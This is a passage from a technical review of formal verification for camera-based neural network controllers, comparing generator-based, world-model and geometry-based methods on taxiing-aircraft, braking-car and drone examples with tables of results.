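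Before the taxiing proof, Serrano, Sylla and Warren joined a decoder to a perception network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking (*Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, 2020). In their first experiment, the decoder's only inputs were the distance and the car's angle to the marking. It had no latents, so it produced exactly one image for each state. They trained it on 10,000 images from the driving simulator AirSim, cropped, converted to black and white, and shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels.

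Serrano and colleagues divided the states into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.6 degrees. For each cell, the solver dReal tried to prove that the estimate is always within 25 centimetres of the true distance or find a state where it isn't. It proved the bound in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no result in 126. The counterexamples lay near the marking when the car was angled one way and about 3 metres from it when angled the other way. The computation took 208 hours, even with up to five cells processed at a time. Unlike many tools for ReLU networks, dReal can handle smooth functions such as the sigmoid, but it often has to split the inputs into very small boxes.

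In the second experiment, half of the training images had a gap of variable width in the line. A conditional VAE learned a latent variable for the gap, while the state inputs continued to determine the distance and angle. If the encoder was too powerful, changing the latent also changed the apparent position of the line, so Serrano and colleagues had to limit the encoder's size. Otherwise, the decoder could have drawn a line 1 metre away for a state with a distance of 2 metres, and the error would have appeared to come from the perception network.

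They also had to redesign the perception network to handle the damaged lines and relaxed the error limit to 50 centimetres. The cells now divided the latent range as well, and of the 242 cells, the solver proved 89 and found counterexamples in 88.

Serrano and colleagues' proof covers one image at a time, not the closed loop. It includes no steering law or equations of motion, so it doesn't show which errors a car would recover from. But their decoder takes the car's position as an input, so the result could in principle be combined with a steering law.

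Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, used larger images. They drove a simulated car around a track in CARLA and converted its camera images to greyscale at 80 × 64 pixels, or 5,120 values. A VAE compressed each image to eight latents. Unlike the other two generators, this one does not take the vehicle's state as input. Instead, the researchers labelled each point in latent space with the steering action for its image.

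To describe all images that call for steering between, say, 0.1 and 0.4, they took latent points with labels in that range, discarded outliers and enclosed the rest in a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. They then joined the decoder to the steering network and used the tool α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the network's output stayed within the same range for every point in the polytope.

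For ordinary images, it proved all five such requirements for both steering networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, and each proof took less than a second. For the two requirements they compared, starting from the pixels of images with altered brightness took roughly seven to eleven times as long. When they retrained the VAE on images with altered brightness or motion blur, NvidiaNet failed the requirement for steering between 0.1 and 0.4 at both levels of brightness change and at the stronger level of blur. ResNet18 failed two requirements when brightness varied between 50% and 150% of the original.

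The meaning of these proofs depends on where the labels come from. Parameshwaran and Wang describe the labels both as actions recorded from the simulator's autopilot and as outputs of the network under test. If the labels come from the autopilot, the proof compares the network with an independent driver. If they come from the network, the proof shows mainly that the network behaves consistently on images that lie between ones it already treats alike. Using the polytope also requires assuming that a point between two right-turn images decodes to another image that calls for a right turn. This would be a poor assumption for the straight-line averages of photographs discussed earlier. A VAE's training makes it more plausible but does not prove it.

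This method doesn't close the loop either, and Parameshwaran and Wang leave reachability analysis to future work. That would take more than extra computing time, because the equations of motion update positions and headings, and none of the eight latents has to correspond to one of these. After the car steers, the verifier has no rule for computing the next region of latent space. The three constructions compare as follows:

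| Work | Inputs of the generator | Image | What the proof bounds | Closes the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrano and colleagues | Distance and angle; one latent in the second experiment | 16 × 16, black and white | Error of the distance estimate | No |
| Katz and colleagues | Offset, heading and two latents | 8 × 16, grey | All future states of the aircraft | Yes |
| Parameshwaran and Wang | Eight latents | 80 × 64, grey | Steering action for one image | No |

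All three pass a set of inputs through the generator and then through the whole perception network. Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that this makes verification computationally demanding, because the generator adds undecided ReLUs to those of the perception network. Using a generator also limits verification to the decoder's reconstructions, which may be blurrier and less varied than the original images.

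Their alternative removes the decoder from the proof. They split a classifier into early layers, which extract features from the image, and final layers, which produce the answer. They then train an invertible encoder that turns the features into latents. The verifier starts with a region of latent space, runs the encoder backwards to get the corresponding features, and passes these through the final layers. As in Cheng and colleagues' analysis of the Audi network, the verifier never processes the early layers. They use the decoder only to turn any counterexample into an image.

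This makes the computation largely independent of image size, but an invertible encoder can't reduce the number of values, so the latent space has as many dimensions as the feature layer. Hanspal and Lomuscio can train individual latents to follow a known change, such as an object's distance or the camera's viewing angle. Such a latent resembles a state variable, and a control loop would need one for each state variable that affects the image. Their experiments check only whether a classifier's answer stays the same as the latents vary, and don't include a vehicle or equations of motion.

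## What it costs to verify larger images and harder scenes

Katz and colleagues' taxiing proof used images of 128 pixels, taken once a second. Later work studied the braking car, which takes twenty 32 × 32 pixel images a second. Each image holds 1,024 values in grey or 3,072 in colour, far fewer than the 1.8 million in Dreossi and colleagues' example. Even so, the first attempt to verify the car at the full rate left more than a third of the starting states undecided, and image size was only part of the reason.

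### Several steps in one network

Cai and colleagues set out to reduce the one-step error of the 2021 method, which loses the link between state and steering angle. They also set out to reduce what they call the multi-step error, which builds up from rounding to whole cells after every step.

To address the one-step error, they compose the equations of motion with the generator and the controller, and bound the next state directly. The simplest way is to add the equations to the network as one more layer and run α,β-CROWN on the combined network. This failed for the aircraft because the tool's first, rough bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the equation of motion is infinite, so the bound on the next heading became infinite too.

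They therefore used the verifier nnenum, which splits undecided ReLUs into cases and returns a star set for each case. Each star set records which steering angle goes with which state. A linear formula with an error margin then replaces the nonlinear equations of motion, and this step preserves the link between state and angle.

To address the multi-step error, they use unrolling, which chains the generator, controller and motion twice into one network. The verifier then rounds to cells only after the second step. Each copy of the generator needs its own latents because conditions may change between images, so the aircraft's network has six inputs instead of four. The verifier also has to check the states after the first step. Otherwise it could miss an aircraft that leaves the runway after one second and is back on it after two.

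From one example cell, the 2021 method marks 55 cells as reachable after two seconds. Composition alone reduces this to 40, and two-step unrolling reduces it to 25. Once the aircraft has settled near the centreline, the remaining sets contain 661, 383 and 240 cells, respectively.

All three methods prove that the original aircraft converges, so the extra precision is only needed when the problem gets slightly harder. Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells and started the aircraft within 9 metres and 10 degrees. The 2021 method and composition alone both failed after 3 seconds, while two-step unrolling completed the proof. With a less-trained controller, the 2021 method failed after 15 seconds and both new methods succeeded.

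With one step, covering all 16,384 cells took the equivalent of 51 hours on a single machine, or about 11 seconds per cell. With two steps, it took 3,955 hours, or about 14 and a half minutes per cell. A likely reason is that nnenum keeps a separate set for each combination of ReLU cases, and the second step adds another copy of the networks, which multiplies the combinations.

### The braking car at different camera rates

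The braking car's networks are too large for nnenum and contain activation functions other than ReLU. But the car's motion is linear, so Cai and colleagues could add it as a network layer and use α,β-CROWN. They simulate runs from a cell, record the range of cells where the runs land, and widen that range until α,β-CROWN proves that no run from the starting cell can land outside it.

The grid divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. Simulation with 5,000 random starts per cell found a crash in 3,463 cells. At twenty images a second, the one-step method proved none of the remaining cells safe, even when the car was almost 60 metres away and moving at less than 0.3 m/s.

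The car's equations of motion explain this. In a twentieth of a second, the creeping car advances by at most 1.5 centimetres and loses at least 0.13 m/s, even if the network doesn't brake. But a car close enough to the edge of its cell still crosses into the next one. The verifier rounds the result out to that whole cell, which contains every speed up to 0.3 m/s, and so discards the loss of speed. Repeating this a hundred times produces a spurious trajectory in which the car creeps all the way to the obstacle. If the verifier rounds only every two steps, the car loses at least 0.25 m/s between roundings, and light braking stops it before the verifier rounds.

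A slower camera has a similar effect, because the car travels further between pictures:

| Images per second | Cells with a simulated crash | Verified, 1 step | Verified, 2 steps | Verified, 3 steps | Unresolved after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

(The appendix of Cai and colleagues attaches the labels 5 and 20 the other way round. This contradicts the main text and is probably a slip.)

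The number of verified cells depends almost entirely on how long the car drives between two roundings. At a tenth of a second, the count is 384 or 390, depending on whether the verifier covers the interval in two short steps or one long one. At a fifth of a second, it is 2,892 or 2,859. Lowering the car's control rate from twenty images a second to five adds 154 cells with a crash and removes 3,520 unresolved ones, so a rate chosen to make verification easier also makes the car slightly more dangerous. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the same conflict between control rate and proof on the aircraft.

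More unrolling would help at the full rate, but Cai and colleagues stopped at three steps. The car's generator has four latents, so the three-step network already has 14 inputs. For the grey images, they report that analysis time grew from 125 hours for one step to 169 for two and 374 for three. For colour images, they used a generator and controller with a combined 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers, and ran the camera at ten images a second. One step then took 2,631 hours and three steps took 3,609, with 776 cells still unresolved. The colour images have three times as many values as the grey ones and took roughly ten to twenty times as long to analyse, but the networks were also larger.

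The braking proofs also cover almost none of the variation the generator learned. In training, each latent came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but in verification each could vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. Four latents drawn at random from the training distribution have about a 1 in 250 million chance of all falling in that range. Since the latents have no physical meaning, nobody can say which weather or light the range corresponds to.

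### A generator with physical latents

Akinwande and colleagues rebuilt the generator so that its latents are measurable quantities. They call the result a stochastic world model, where a world model is a network that learns to produce an environment's observations. The state determines where things are in the image, and the latents determine only how they look.

For the colour version of the braking car, a linear layer first turns the state into 32 small maps of 4 × 4 values. Three further stages each double the resolution, which leaves 8 maps of 32 × 32 values, and a last layer mixes these into a colour image. The only latent, z, is the altitude of the sun, between 0 and 90 degrees. The model uses it to adjust each of the eight maps:

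adjusted map = (1 + a(z)) × map + b(z)

Both a and b are linear functions of z, with separate coefficients for each map. Every pixel of a map is multiplied by the same factor and shifted by the same amount, so the sun can brighten or dim a map but not move anything in it. A second adjustment of this kind acts on the three colours of the finished image. Training starts with a and b at zero, so the sun has no effect on the generator's output at first, and the model learns the effect of light from there.

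Under this formula, the sun can change only the strength of eight fixed patterns for a given state, so the generator cannot show a shadow moving across the road. Moving shadows caused TaxiNet to fail in Fremont and colleagues' afternoon tests, and a proof that uses such a generator could miss a failure of that kind.

This design lets a verifier bound every layer. Many image networks normalise values by dividing by a standard deviation computed from the same image, and verifiers bound that division loosely. This model uses batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers. The one awkward operation is the product in the formula above, because the factor depends on the sun and the map depends on the state, and both are uncertain.

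A standard set of four linear inequalities, the McCormick relaxation, encloses such a product. If a factor f lies between 1 and 2 and a map value m lies between 0 and 3, then f × m is

- at least m, and at least 3f + 2m − 6
- at most 2m, and at most 3f + m − 3

When f and m are both 1.5, their true product is 2.25, but the inequalities allow any value from 1.5 to 3. Narrower ranges give tighter limits, so it helps to split the range of the state or of the sun's altitude into smaller pieces.

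Akinwande and colleagues collected 13,056 images from 240 simulated drives in CARLA, keeping the sun's altitude fixed during each drive. They trained the colour model on 150 drives and kept the other 90 for validation and testing. The model has 28,591 parameters and took about 30 seconds to train on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The proof allows the sun's altitude to differ in every image, which is harsher than reality, but the range now has a physical meaning because the result covers every altitude from the horizon to the zenith, as this model draws it.

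### From falsification to backward analysis

The verification procedure divides the starting states into the same 10,000 cells and applies a series of analyses to them. Analyses that need less computation run first, and each later one receives only what the earlier ones left unresolved.

The program first tries to falsify each cell by simulating 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents, followed by a few rounds targeted at likely failures. It recomputes any crash in higher precision before counting it. One confirmed crash marks the whole cell as falsified, even if other states in the cell are safe.

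Forward analysis then follows each remaining cell as a box of possible distances and speeds. It succeeds if the highest possible speed falls to zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive. It runs for at most 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, which is how long a car at 30 m/s takes to stop without braking. The analysis does not round to the grid after each step, so the imaginary creeping car does not appear.

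If the box grows too loose, refinement tightens it in two ways. It can adjust the straight lines that enclose each ReLU. For an input between −1 and 1, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU's graph, and the best slope differs from cell to cell. Refinement can also cut the cell into smaller pieces, usually up to a 6 × 6 grid, in which each piece measures 10 centimetres by 0.05 m/s. The cell is verified only if every piece is verified.

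Symbolic analysis, which is Cai and colleagues' unrolling with some optimisations, may take up to an hour and decided only three cells. Akinwande and colleagues say they don't yet know why it helps so little.

Backward analysis starts from collision states and over-approximates the set of states that could lead to them. The forward analysis can then stop as soon as its box does not overlap this set. Suppose the forward bounds place the car 12 to 20 metres from the obstacle at 5 to 9 m/s, and would become useless if carried much further. Suppose also that the network applies at least half braking for every image it could receive at distances below 20 metres. With its constants, the car then stops within about 8 metres even from 9 m/s. No state in the box can therefore lead to a collision, and the proof is complete without following the box until the car stops.

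On the grey images, forward analysis verified 2,208 cells, refinement 551, and backward analysis 3,774, so more than half of the verified cells depended on backward analysis.

### Reading the results for 10,000 cells

The grey results use the same generator, so they compare the two verification methods on one problem. The colour result uses the new world model:

| Generator | Method | GPU-hours | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
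|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale cGAN | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale cGAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The hours (time on one graphics processor) in the first row can't be compared with those in the other two. Akinwande and colleagues used H100s, while Cai and colleagues added up times from several different kinds of machines. The appendix by Cai and colleagues also gives the 374 hours for the controller that runs ten times a second, but the cell counts in the first row are for the one that runs twenty times a second.

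In the second row, the 2,669 cells that the older method could also verify took less than 10 hours, or about 13 seconds each. The 3,868 cells that it had left unverified took about 1,030 hours, or 16 minutes each, a difference that an average over all the cells would hide.

The cell counts also need interpreting, because the network's output can affect the outcome in only about 2,900 of the 10,000 cells. This estimate uses Dreossi and colleagues' comparison of perfect with useless perception, together with the car's constants. Roughly 3,300 cells contain a starting state from which even full braking comes too late. In roughly 3,800 others, the car stops in time even if the network never triggers braking.

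The first row's 2,669 verified cells don't even include all those where the car is safe whatever the network does, which again suggests that the obstacle is rounding rather than images. In the second row, verification settles all of the cells where vision matters. In the third row, if the unresolved cells all lie in the region where vision matters, as seems likely, verification has settled a little over a third of that region.

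That gap exists almost entirely because Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 cells. Their analysis had failed on only three. They expect the complete colour result to take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The estimate assumes that the last fifth of the cells will take as large a share of the time as it did on the grey images, where the first 80% took 160 hours and the rest took 880.

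The colour result also depends on a substitution. The colour system that Cai and colleagues released estimates the distance with a network that uses attention, a type of layer that weights each part of the image by numbers computed from the other parts. Uncertain quantities multiply each other throughout such a layer, and good bounds for it are still an open problem. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network for the main result and measured what attention would have cost:

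| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified in about 10 GPU-hours | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Released size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

At equal size and accuracy, attention roughly halves the number of verified cells. The large network is more than twice as accurate as the convolutional one, so an engineer would prefer it for the car, but it takes twelve times as long to verify per cell and its safety is the hardest to prove.

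A third state variable would be an even bigger problem for all these methods. If it were also divided into 100 intervals, the grid would have a million cells. At 374 hours per 10,000 cells, verification would take more than four years on a single machine.

### Leaving out the latents

The opposite approach is to have no latents. In December 2025, Geng, Zhou and colleagues proposed a generator that produces exactly one image for each state, in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. They later extended the paper and retitled it *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. The comparison of boxes, linear bounds and star sets given earlier comes from the extended version.

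Training the generator minimizes two errors at once. One is the difference between its image and the camera's, with extra weight on dark pixels because the objects that matter in these scenes are mostly darker than the background. The other is the difference between the controller's actions on the two images. The second error matters because a small blemish can mislead a controller even if the image looks right. For a simulated car climbing a hill, runs with the generator's images drifted from runs with the camera's images by 3.05% of the state range when training left out the second error, and by 0.07% when training included it.

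They then compared this generator with a cGAN that has two latents, using the same verifier and the same ten boxes of starting states:

| Loop | Generator | Mean squared image error | Average error in action | Width of the bound on the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | cGAN | 0.0254 | 0.123 | 1.83 |
| Braking car | Deterministic | 0.0080 | 0.025 | 0.48 |
| Cart and pole | cGAN | 0.0273 | 0.064 | 0.963 |
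| Cart and pole | Deterministic | 0.0019 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

(A separate run in the same paper gives 0.62 for the deterministic braking car.) Dropping the latents accounts for most of the tightening. For the cart and pole, it narrows the bound from 0.963 to 0.015 even without the second training error. The latents widen the range of every pixel, including background pixels irrelevant to control, and the verifier has to propagate these wider ranges through twenty steps.

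The comparison favours the deterministic generator, though, because Geng and colleagues assume a camera that produces one image per state, and train on such pairs. Latents then have no variation to represent and can only make the generator worse. On a road seen at noon and at dusk, one state has many images. A deterministic generator produces only one of them, so it will learn a compromise, such as an average brightness that the camera might never record. The verifier's proof would then not cover the road at noon or dusk. Geng and colleagues expect trouble with large lighting changes and cluttered backgrounds.

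Training on the controller's actions also has a drawback. When they raised the weight on the action error a thousandfold, from 0.1 to 100, the runs stayed close to the real ones but the images got several times worse. They note that the generator then fits the controller rather than the camera. A new controller would therefore need a new generator. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this by training on the images alone.

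The second contribution concerns where to cut a cell that the verifier can't decide. Cutting every dimension of a four-dimensional cell in half gives 16 pieces, so it pays to cut one dimension at a time and choose it well. For each dimension i, the program cuts the cell in half, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and adds up how much the controller's actions differ along the two runs:

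score(i) = |u₀ − u₀′| + |u₁ − u₁′| + … + |u₁₉ − u₁₉′|

Here u₀ to u₁₉ are the twenty actions in one run, and u₀′ to u₁₉′ are those in the other. The program cuts the dimension with the highest score, because that cut narrows the range of actions in each half the most. Geng and colleagues call this action-guided splitting.

Action-guided splitting works better because it sums its scores over the whole run. Two cars that differ only in their brakes start with the same image and the same action, and diverge only later. A rule that uses only the current image gives the brakes a score of zero, so it never splits the set along that parameter. On the cart and pole, such a rule left 86% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds. Action-guided splitting left 8% undecided, and it was the only rule to settle 90% of the set in that time.

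That rule doesn't suit a cell that contains both safe and unsafe states. No bound, however tight, can settle such a cell, so the cut should separate the two. The program fits a statistical model to 1,000 simulated runs, uses it to predict where the boundary between safe and unsafe states lies, and cuts there. The prediction affects only the order and place of the cuts. Every verdict still comes from the verifier, so a bad prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. With only two state variables, simpler rules did about as well.

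### Faithful generators and verifiable ones

A proof about a generator is more useful the closer its images are to the camera's, although none of this work establishes a formal link between the two. One would expect a generator that closely matches the camera to need a large network, and a large network to be hard to verify. The colour generator of Cai and colleagues is large and hard to verify. At the full rate of twenty images a second, Akinwande and colleagues could not load the verification problem into the memory of an H100 GPU.

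The first half is less clear. They tested each generator on images kept out of the world models' training, using two measures. Root mean square error gives the typical difference per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares the patterns in two images and is 1 when the images are identical.

| Scene | Generator | Parameters | Root mean square error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
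| Runway | Convolutional GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Runway | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Runway | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Runway | World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.033 | 0.898 |
| Runway | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Road, grey | cGAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Road, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Road, colour | GAN with attention | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
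| Road, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

In every scene, the smallest world model beats GANs many times its size. This is presumably in part because a GAN learns to produce images that pass for real ones, while the world model learns to reproduce the specific image for each state.

The road figures probably exaggerate the gap. Cai and colleagues did not publish their training images, so their generators may have learned a somewhat different scene from the one in the test. The colour world model also received the sun's true altitude for each test image, while the GANs' latents were set to zero. The runway comparison is fairer, because the convolutional GAN was trained on the same images as the world models, and the other was distilled from a GAN whose training data even included the test images. On the runway, the small world model's lead shrinks to about 0.01 to 0.02 in structural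 similarity.

Larger world models produce more faithful images of the runway, with structural similarity rising from 0.867 at 50,000 parameters to 0.904 at 231,000. The road images are still far from accurate, with an error of 0.118, or about 30 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Improving them may well require a larger model or latents besides the sun's altitude, and either would loosen the bounds. The effect on verification is unknown because Akinwande and colleagues did not run their verification procedure on the runway models, the only ones they built in several sizes.

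## Computing the image from the geometry of the scene

A learned generator's images can differ from the camera's in any pixel, and nobody has a bound on the difference. But part of the map from state to image doesn't have to be learned. A short formula gives where each point of a scene appears in the image, and simulators are built on it. An analyst can therefore try to write down the map instead of training a network to imitate it.

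Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, proposed putting the entire simulator into the logical formula that a verifier has to prove:

for every setting s: Φ(s, N(sim(s)))

Here s is a setting of the simulator's parameters, sim(s) is the image the simulator draws from s, N is the network, and Φ is the requirement. Because s lists the pedestrians and their positions, Φ can refer to them directly instead of describing them in pixels.

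Girard-Satabin and colleagues ran their test on black-and-white images of up to 7 × 7 pixels. Each white pixel was an obstacle, and the network had to raise an alarm if one lay in the bottom half. The solver z3 proved that the network never missed such an obstacle, taking 0.04 seconds at 3 × 3 pixels and 434 seconds at 7 × 7. Three other solvers failed to finish the 7 × 7 case within an hour. The simulator's part of the formula only required each pixel to be 0 or 1, so the proof involved no camera geometry. They left the encoding of a realistic simulator to future work. Other researchers have since written down cameras and scenes that are much simpler than those in a realistic simulator.

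### Projecting a runway corner

The usual starting point is the pinhole camera, in which light from each point passes through one small hole and lands on a flat sensor. Suppose a point lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead. It appears in the picture at

u = fX/Z, v = fY/Z

where u and v count pixels to the right of the picture's centre and above it, and f is the focal length expressed in pixels. Doubling the distance halves both u and v. For CARLA's default camera, f is 400.

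Suppose an aircraft is approaching a runway 40 metres wide. It is in line with the centreline, 1,000 metres before the near end and 100 metres up, and its camera points straight ahead. The near right corner of the runway then has X = 20, Y = −100 and Z = 1,000, so it appears at u = 8 and v = −40.

A verifier needs the same result for a whole cell of states. If the distance is between 900 and 1,100 metres and the altitude between 95 and 105 metres, then u ranges from 400 × 20/1,100 ≈ 7.3 to 400 × 20/900 ≈ 8.9, and v ranges from −400 × 105/900 ≈ −46.7 to −400 × 95/1,100 ≈ −34.5. For every state in the cell, including those nobody has simulated, the corner therefore falls in one of two pixel columns and one of thirteen rows.

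Each of these ranges is exact, but together they don't capture the relationship between u and v, which depend on the same distance. At an altitude of exactly 100 metres, v always equals −5u, but the ranges also allow u = 7.3 with v = −44.4, which would require the aircraft to be 1,100 metres and 900 metres away at once.

To produce an image from the corners, the renderer also has to determine which pixels each line or surface covers and which surfaces hide others. These yes-or-no decisions can change abruptly as the camera moves, and most of the work in the methods below goes into handling them.

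### Drawing the runway with ReLUs

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) modelled the camera of a landing aircraft as a ReLU network, calculating its weights from the geometry of the scene instead of training them. They placed this network in front of the controller, as Katz and colleagues did with their generator, so that a verifier could analyse the two as a single network.

The scene consists of two lines, the edges of a runway 40 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. The image has 16 × 16 pixels, and a pixel is 1 if a line passes through it and 0 otherwise.

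The division by Z is an obstacle because a ReLU network can compute only functions made of linear pieces. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid it by describing the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image, at (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), instead of by its position and pitch. This moves the division into the equations of motion, which the network verifier doesn't have to process.

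The camera network then has to work out which pixels the line passes through. It tests whether the line crosses any of a pixel's four borders. Two segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, and for each end a formula gives a number whose sign shows the side. These formulas are linear in the ζ's except for the term ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry add that term as a fifth variable. To compare the signs of two numbers a and b, the network computes

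|a + b| − |a| − |b|

which is 0 if the signs agree and negative if they differ. For 3 and 2 it gives 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, and for 3 and −2 it gives 1 − 3 − 2 = −4. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This requires 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or 34,816 for two lines in a 16 × 16 image. The controller has only two layers of 128 neurons, so the camera is over a hundred times larger. At 224 × 224 pixels, the standard input size of VGG-16, the camera would need 6.8 million ReLUs.

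Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that their network produces the same images as the pinhole camera. This can't be strictly true, because a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1 when the line enters it, whereas the output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input. The network can make the change very steep, but some images must still differ when the line is close to a pixel's border.

To verify the loop, they divide the new state space into 16³ = 4,096 regions. They compute the controller's action at the centre of each region and let the action elsewhere in the region differ from it by up to μ. They then raise μ to find the largest deviation at which the requirement still holds, and arrive at 1.1. Finally, the verifier PeregriNN has to prove that the controller stays within this limit in every region, which took 76 seconds per region on average.

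They report that the controller is safe, but the requirement was modest. The aircraft had to avoid one unsafe region, around an altitude of 200 metres with the nose pitched by 1 radian, and they checked this for 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. The controller outputs a pitch rate, so a tolerance of 1.1 means 63 degrees per second, which suggests that almost any controller would have passed. They report timings for 100 random regions and for the first 500. At the same rate, all 4,096 would take about 86 hours.

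### Regions from which the picture is identical

Another method uses the jumps that a ReLU network can't reproduce. A camera that rounds each corner to a whole pixel often records the same picture after a small movement. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) calls a set of positions with identical pictures an image-invariant region.

The vehicle is a drone that follows a road past obstacles. It takes a colour image of 49 × 49 pixels about thirty times a second, and a network outputs "left", "straight" or "right" for each image. The scene is a collection of triangles with a colour at each corner, as is usual in computer graphics.

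A corner stays in pixel column 8 as long as 8 ≤ fX/Z < 9. Multiplying by Z, which is positive, gives

8Z ≤ fX < 9Z

X and Z are differences between the corner's position and the camera's, so these are linear inequalities in the camera's position. They describe a shape with flat sides. For the runway corner 1,000 metres ahead, the shape is 2.5 metres wide, because the aircraft has to move that far sideways to shift the corner by one pixel. The camera records an identical picture wherever the shapes for all the corners, rows as well as columns, overlap. (Triangles that extend beyond the edge of the picture need some further conditions.)

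The program AirVerif divides the starting positions into such regions and runs the network once for each. Every position in a region yields the same picture and therefore the same command, so AirVerif can move the whole region at once. It checks whether the region hits a triangle on the way, divides the moved region into new ones, and repeats these steps until the drone has passed a finishing plane.

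AirVerif treats the network as a black box, so it needs no bounds on the network, and the network's size and activation functions don't matter. Unlike over-approximation, the procedure is guaranteed to end with the right answer, safe or unsafe. This guarantee relies on the drone always moving forward by some minimum amount, so that it reaches the plane after a limited number of steps, each of which produces only finitely many regions.

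A finite number of regions can still be far too many. In this camera, a pixel covers about 15 by 11 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres, so a movement of 1 centimetre rarely shifts any particular corner into another pixel. But if the scene has 500 corners scattered at that distance, about 34 will change column somewhere within a centimetre of sideways movement, and about 46 will change row within a centimetre of vertical movement. These changes divide a square centimetre of positions into some 1,600 regions, and each region divides again after the next command.

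Habeeb and colleagues started the drone in a cube 1 centimetre wide and had it fly 9.5 metres. AirVerif proved safety in under four minutes in a scene with 39 edges, but had produced no answer after 30 minutes in one with 66. A second version groups regions that receive the same command, encloses them in one larger shape and moves that shape. Because the larger shape includes positions the drone can't reach, the program must trace every apparent collision back to the start to check whether it is real. This version handled a scene with 636 edges in 28 minutes. With 786 edges, the solver could no longer list all the pictures visible from the cube, and the researchers proved safety for only a quarter of the cube.

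### A range of colours for each pixel

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) presents CamVerif, a program that uses interval images first and exact images only when necessary. An interval image covers a region of camera positions. For each pixel, it stores the lowest and highest red, green and blue values that the camera could record from anywhere in the region.

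CamVerif calculates the ranges one triangle at a time and then combines them by depth. In the researchers' example, a red triangle is 10 to 10.5 metres away and a green one is at least 20 metres away. If the red triangle covers a pixel from every camera position in the region, the pixel must be red, so CamVerif ignores the green triangle. At the red triangle's border, a pixel may be red, green or background white, depending on the camera position. The smallest range that includes these three colours is 0 to 255 in every channel, so the interval image allows any colour there, including blue.

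For each of the three commands, α,β-CROWN then determines whether any image within the ranges could produce it. CamVerif moves the region according to every command that remains possible. If one of the resulting paths hits something, CamVerif traces the colliding part back to the last point where several commands were possible and computes a new interval image for that smaller region. If the result is still inconclusive, it cuts the region into smaller cubes. As a last resort, it divides those cubes into regions within which the image doesn't change, so the final answer is still exact.

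The programs proved safety in the following scenes, starting from a cube 1 centimetre wide and using 49 × 49 pixels throughout:

| Scene | Edges | Distance flown or driven | AirVerif | CamVerif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple road | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Road with more obstacles | 636 | 10.5 m | 28 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Road with still more | 786 | 10.5 m | no result | 1.2 hours |
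| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | no result | 48 minutes |
| Warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | no result | 36 hours |
| London streets | 95,850 | 10.5 m | no result | 76 hours |

Interval images extend the method to larger scenes, but they are not always faster. In one scene with only 39 edges, their loose ranges led to three false collisions. CamVerif had to examine 240 smaller pieces to rule them out, which took over three hours, while AirVerif took two minutes.

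The London results are also weak evidence about the network. In a second London scene, with 68,400 edges, CamVerif examined 403 regions and excluded no commands. The proof succeeded because no combination of the three commands could lead to a collision within 10.5 metres, so the drone would have been safe with any network. In the scene in the table, CamVerif excluded 5 of 1,191 possible commands. On the simple road, by contrast, it excluded all but one command at every step, so the proof followed the path the network chose.

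CamVerif still cannot handle longer distances. When Habeeb and colleagues moved the target to 25.5 metres in five of the larger scenes, it reached no verdict on any of them in 20 hours.

In both papers the camera always points in the same direction. A drone that receives the command "left" moves diagonally forward without turning, the kind of motion that changes a picture most. A fixed direction also excludes the taxiing aircraft, whose heading is one of its two state variables. The 2023 paper outlines how the regions could take orientation into account, and the later one still lists this as future work.

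### Moving the parts of a picture

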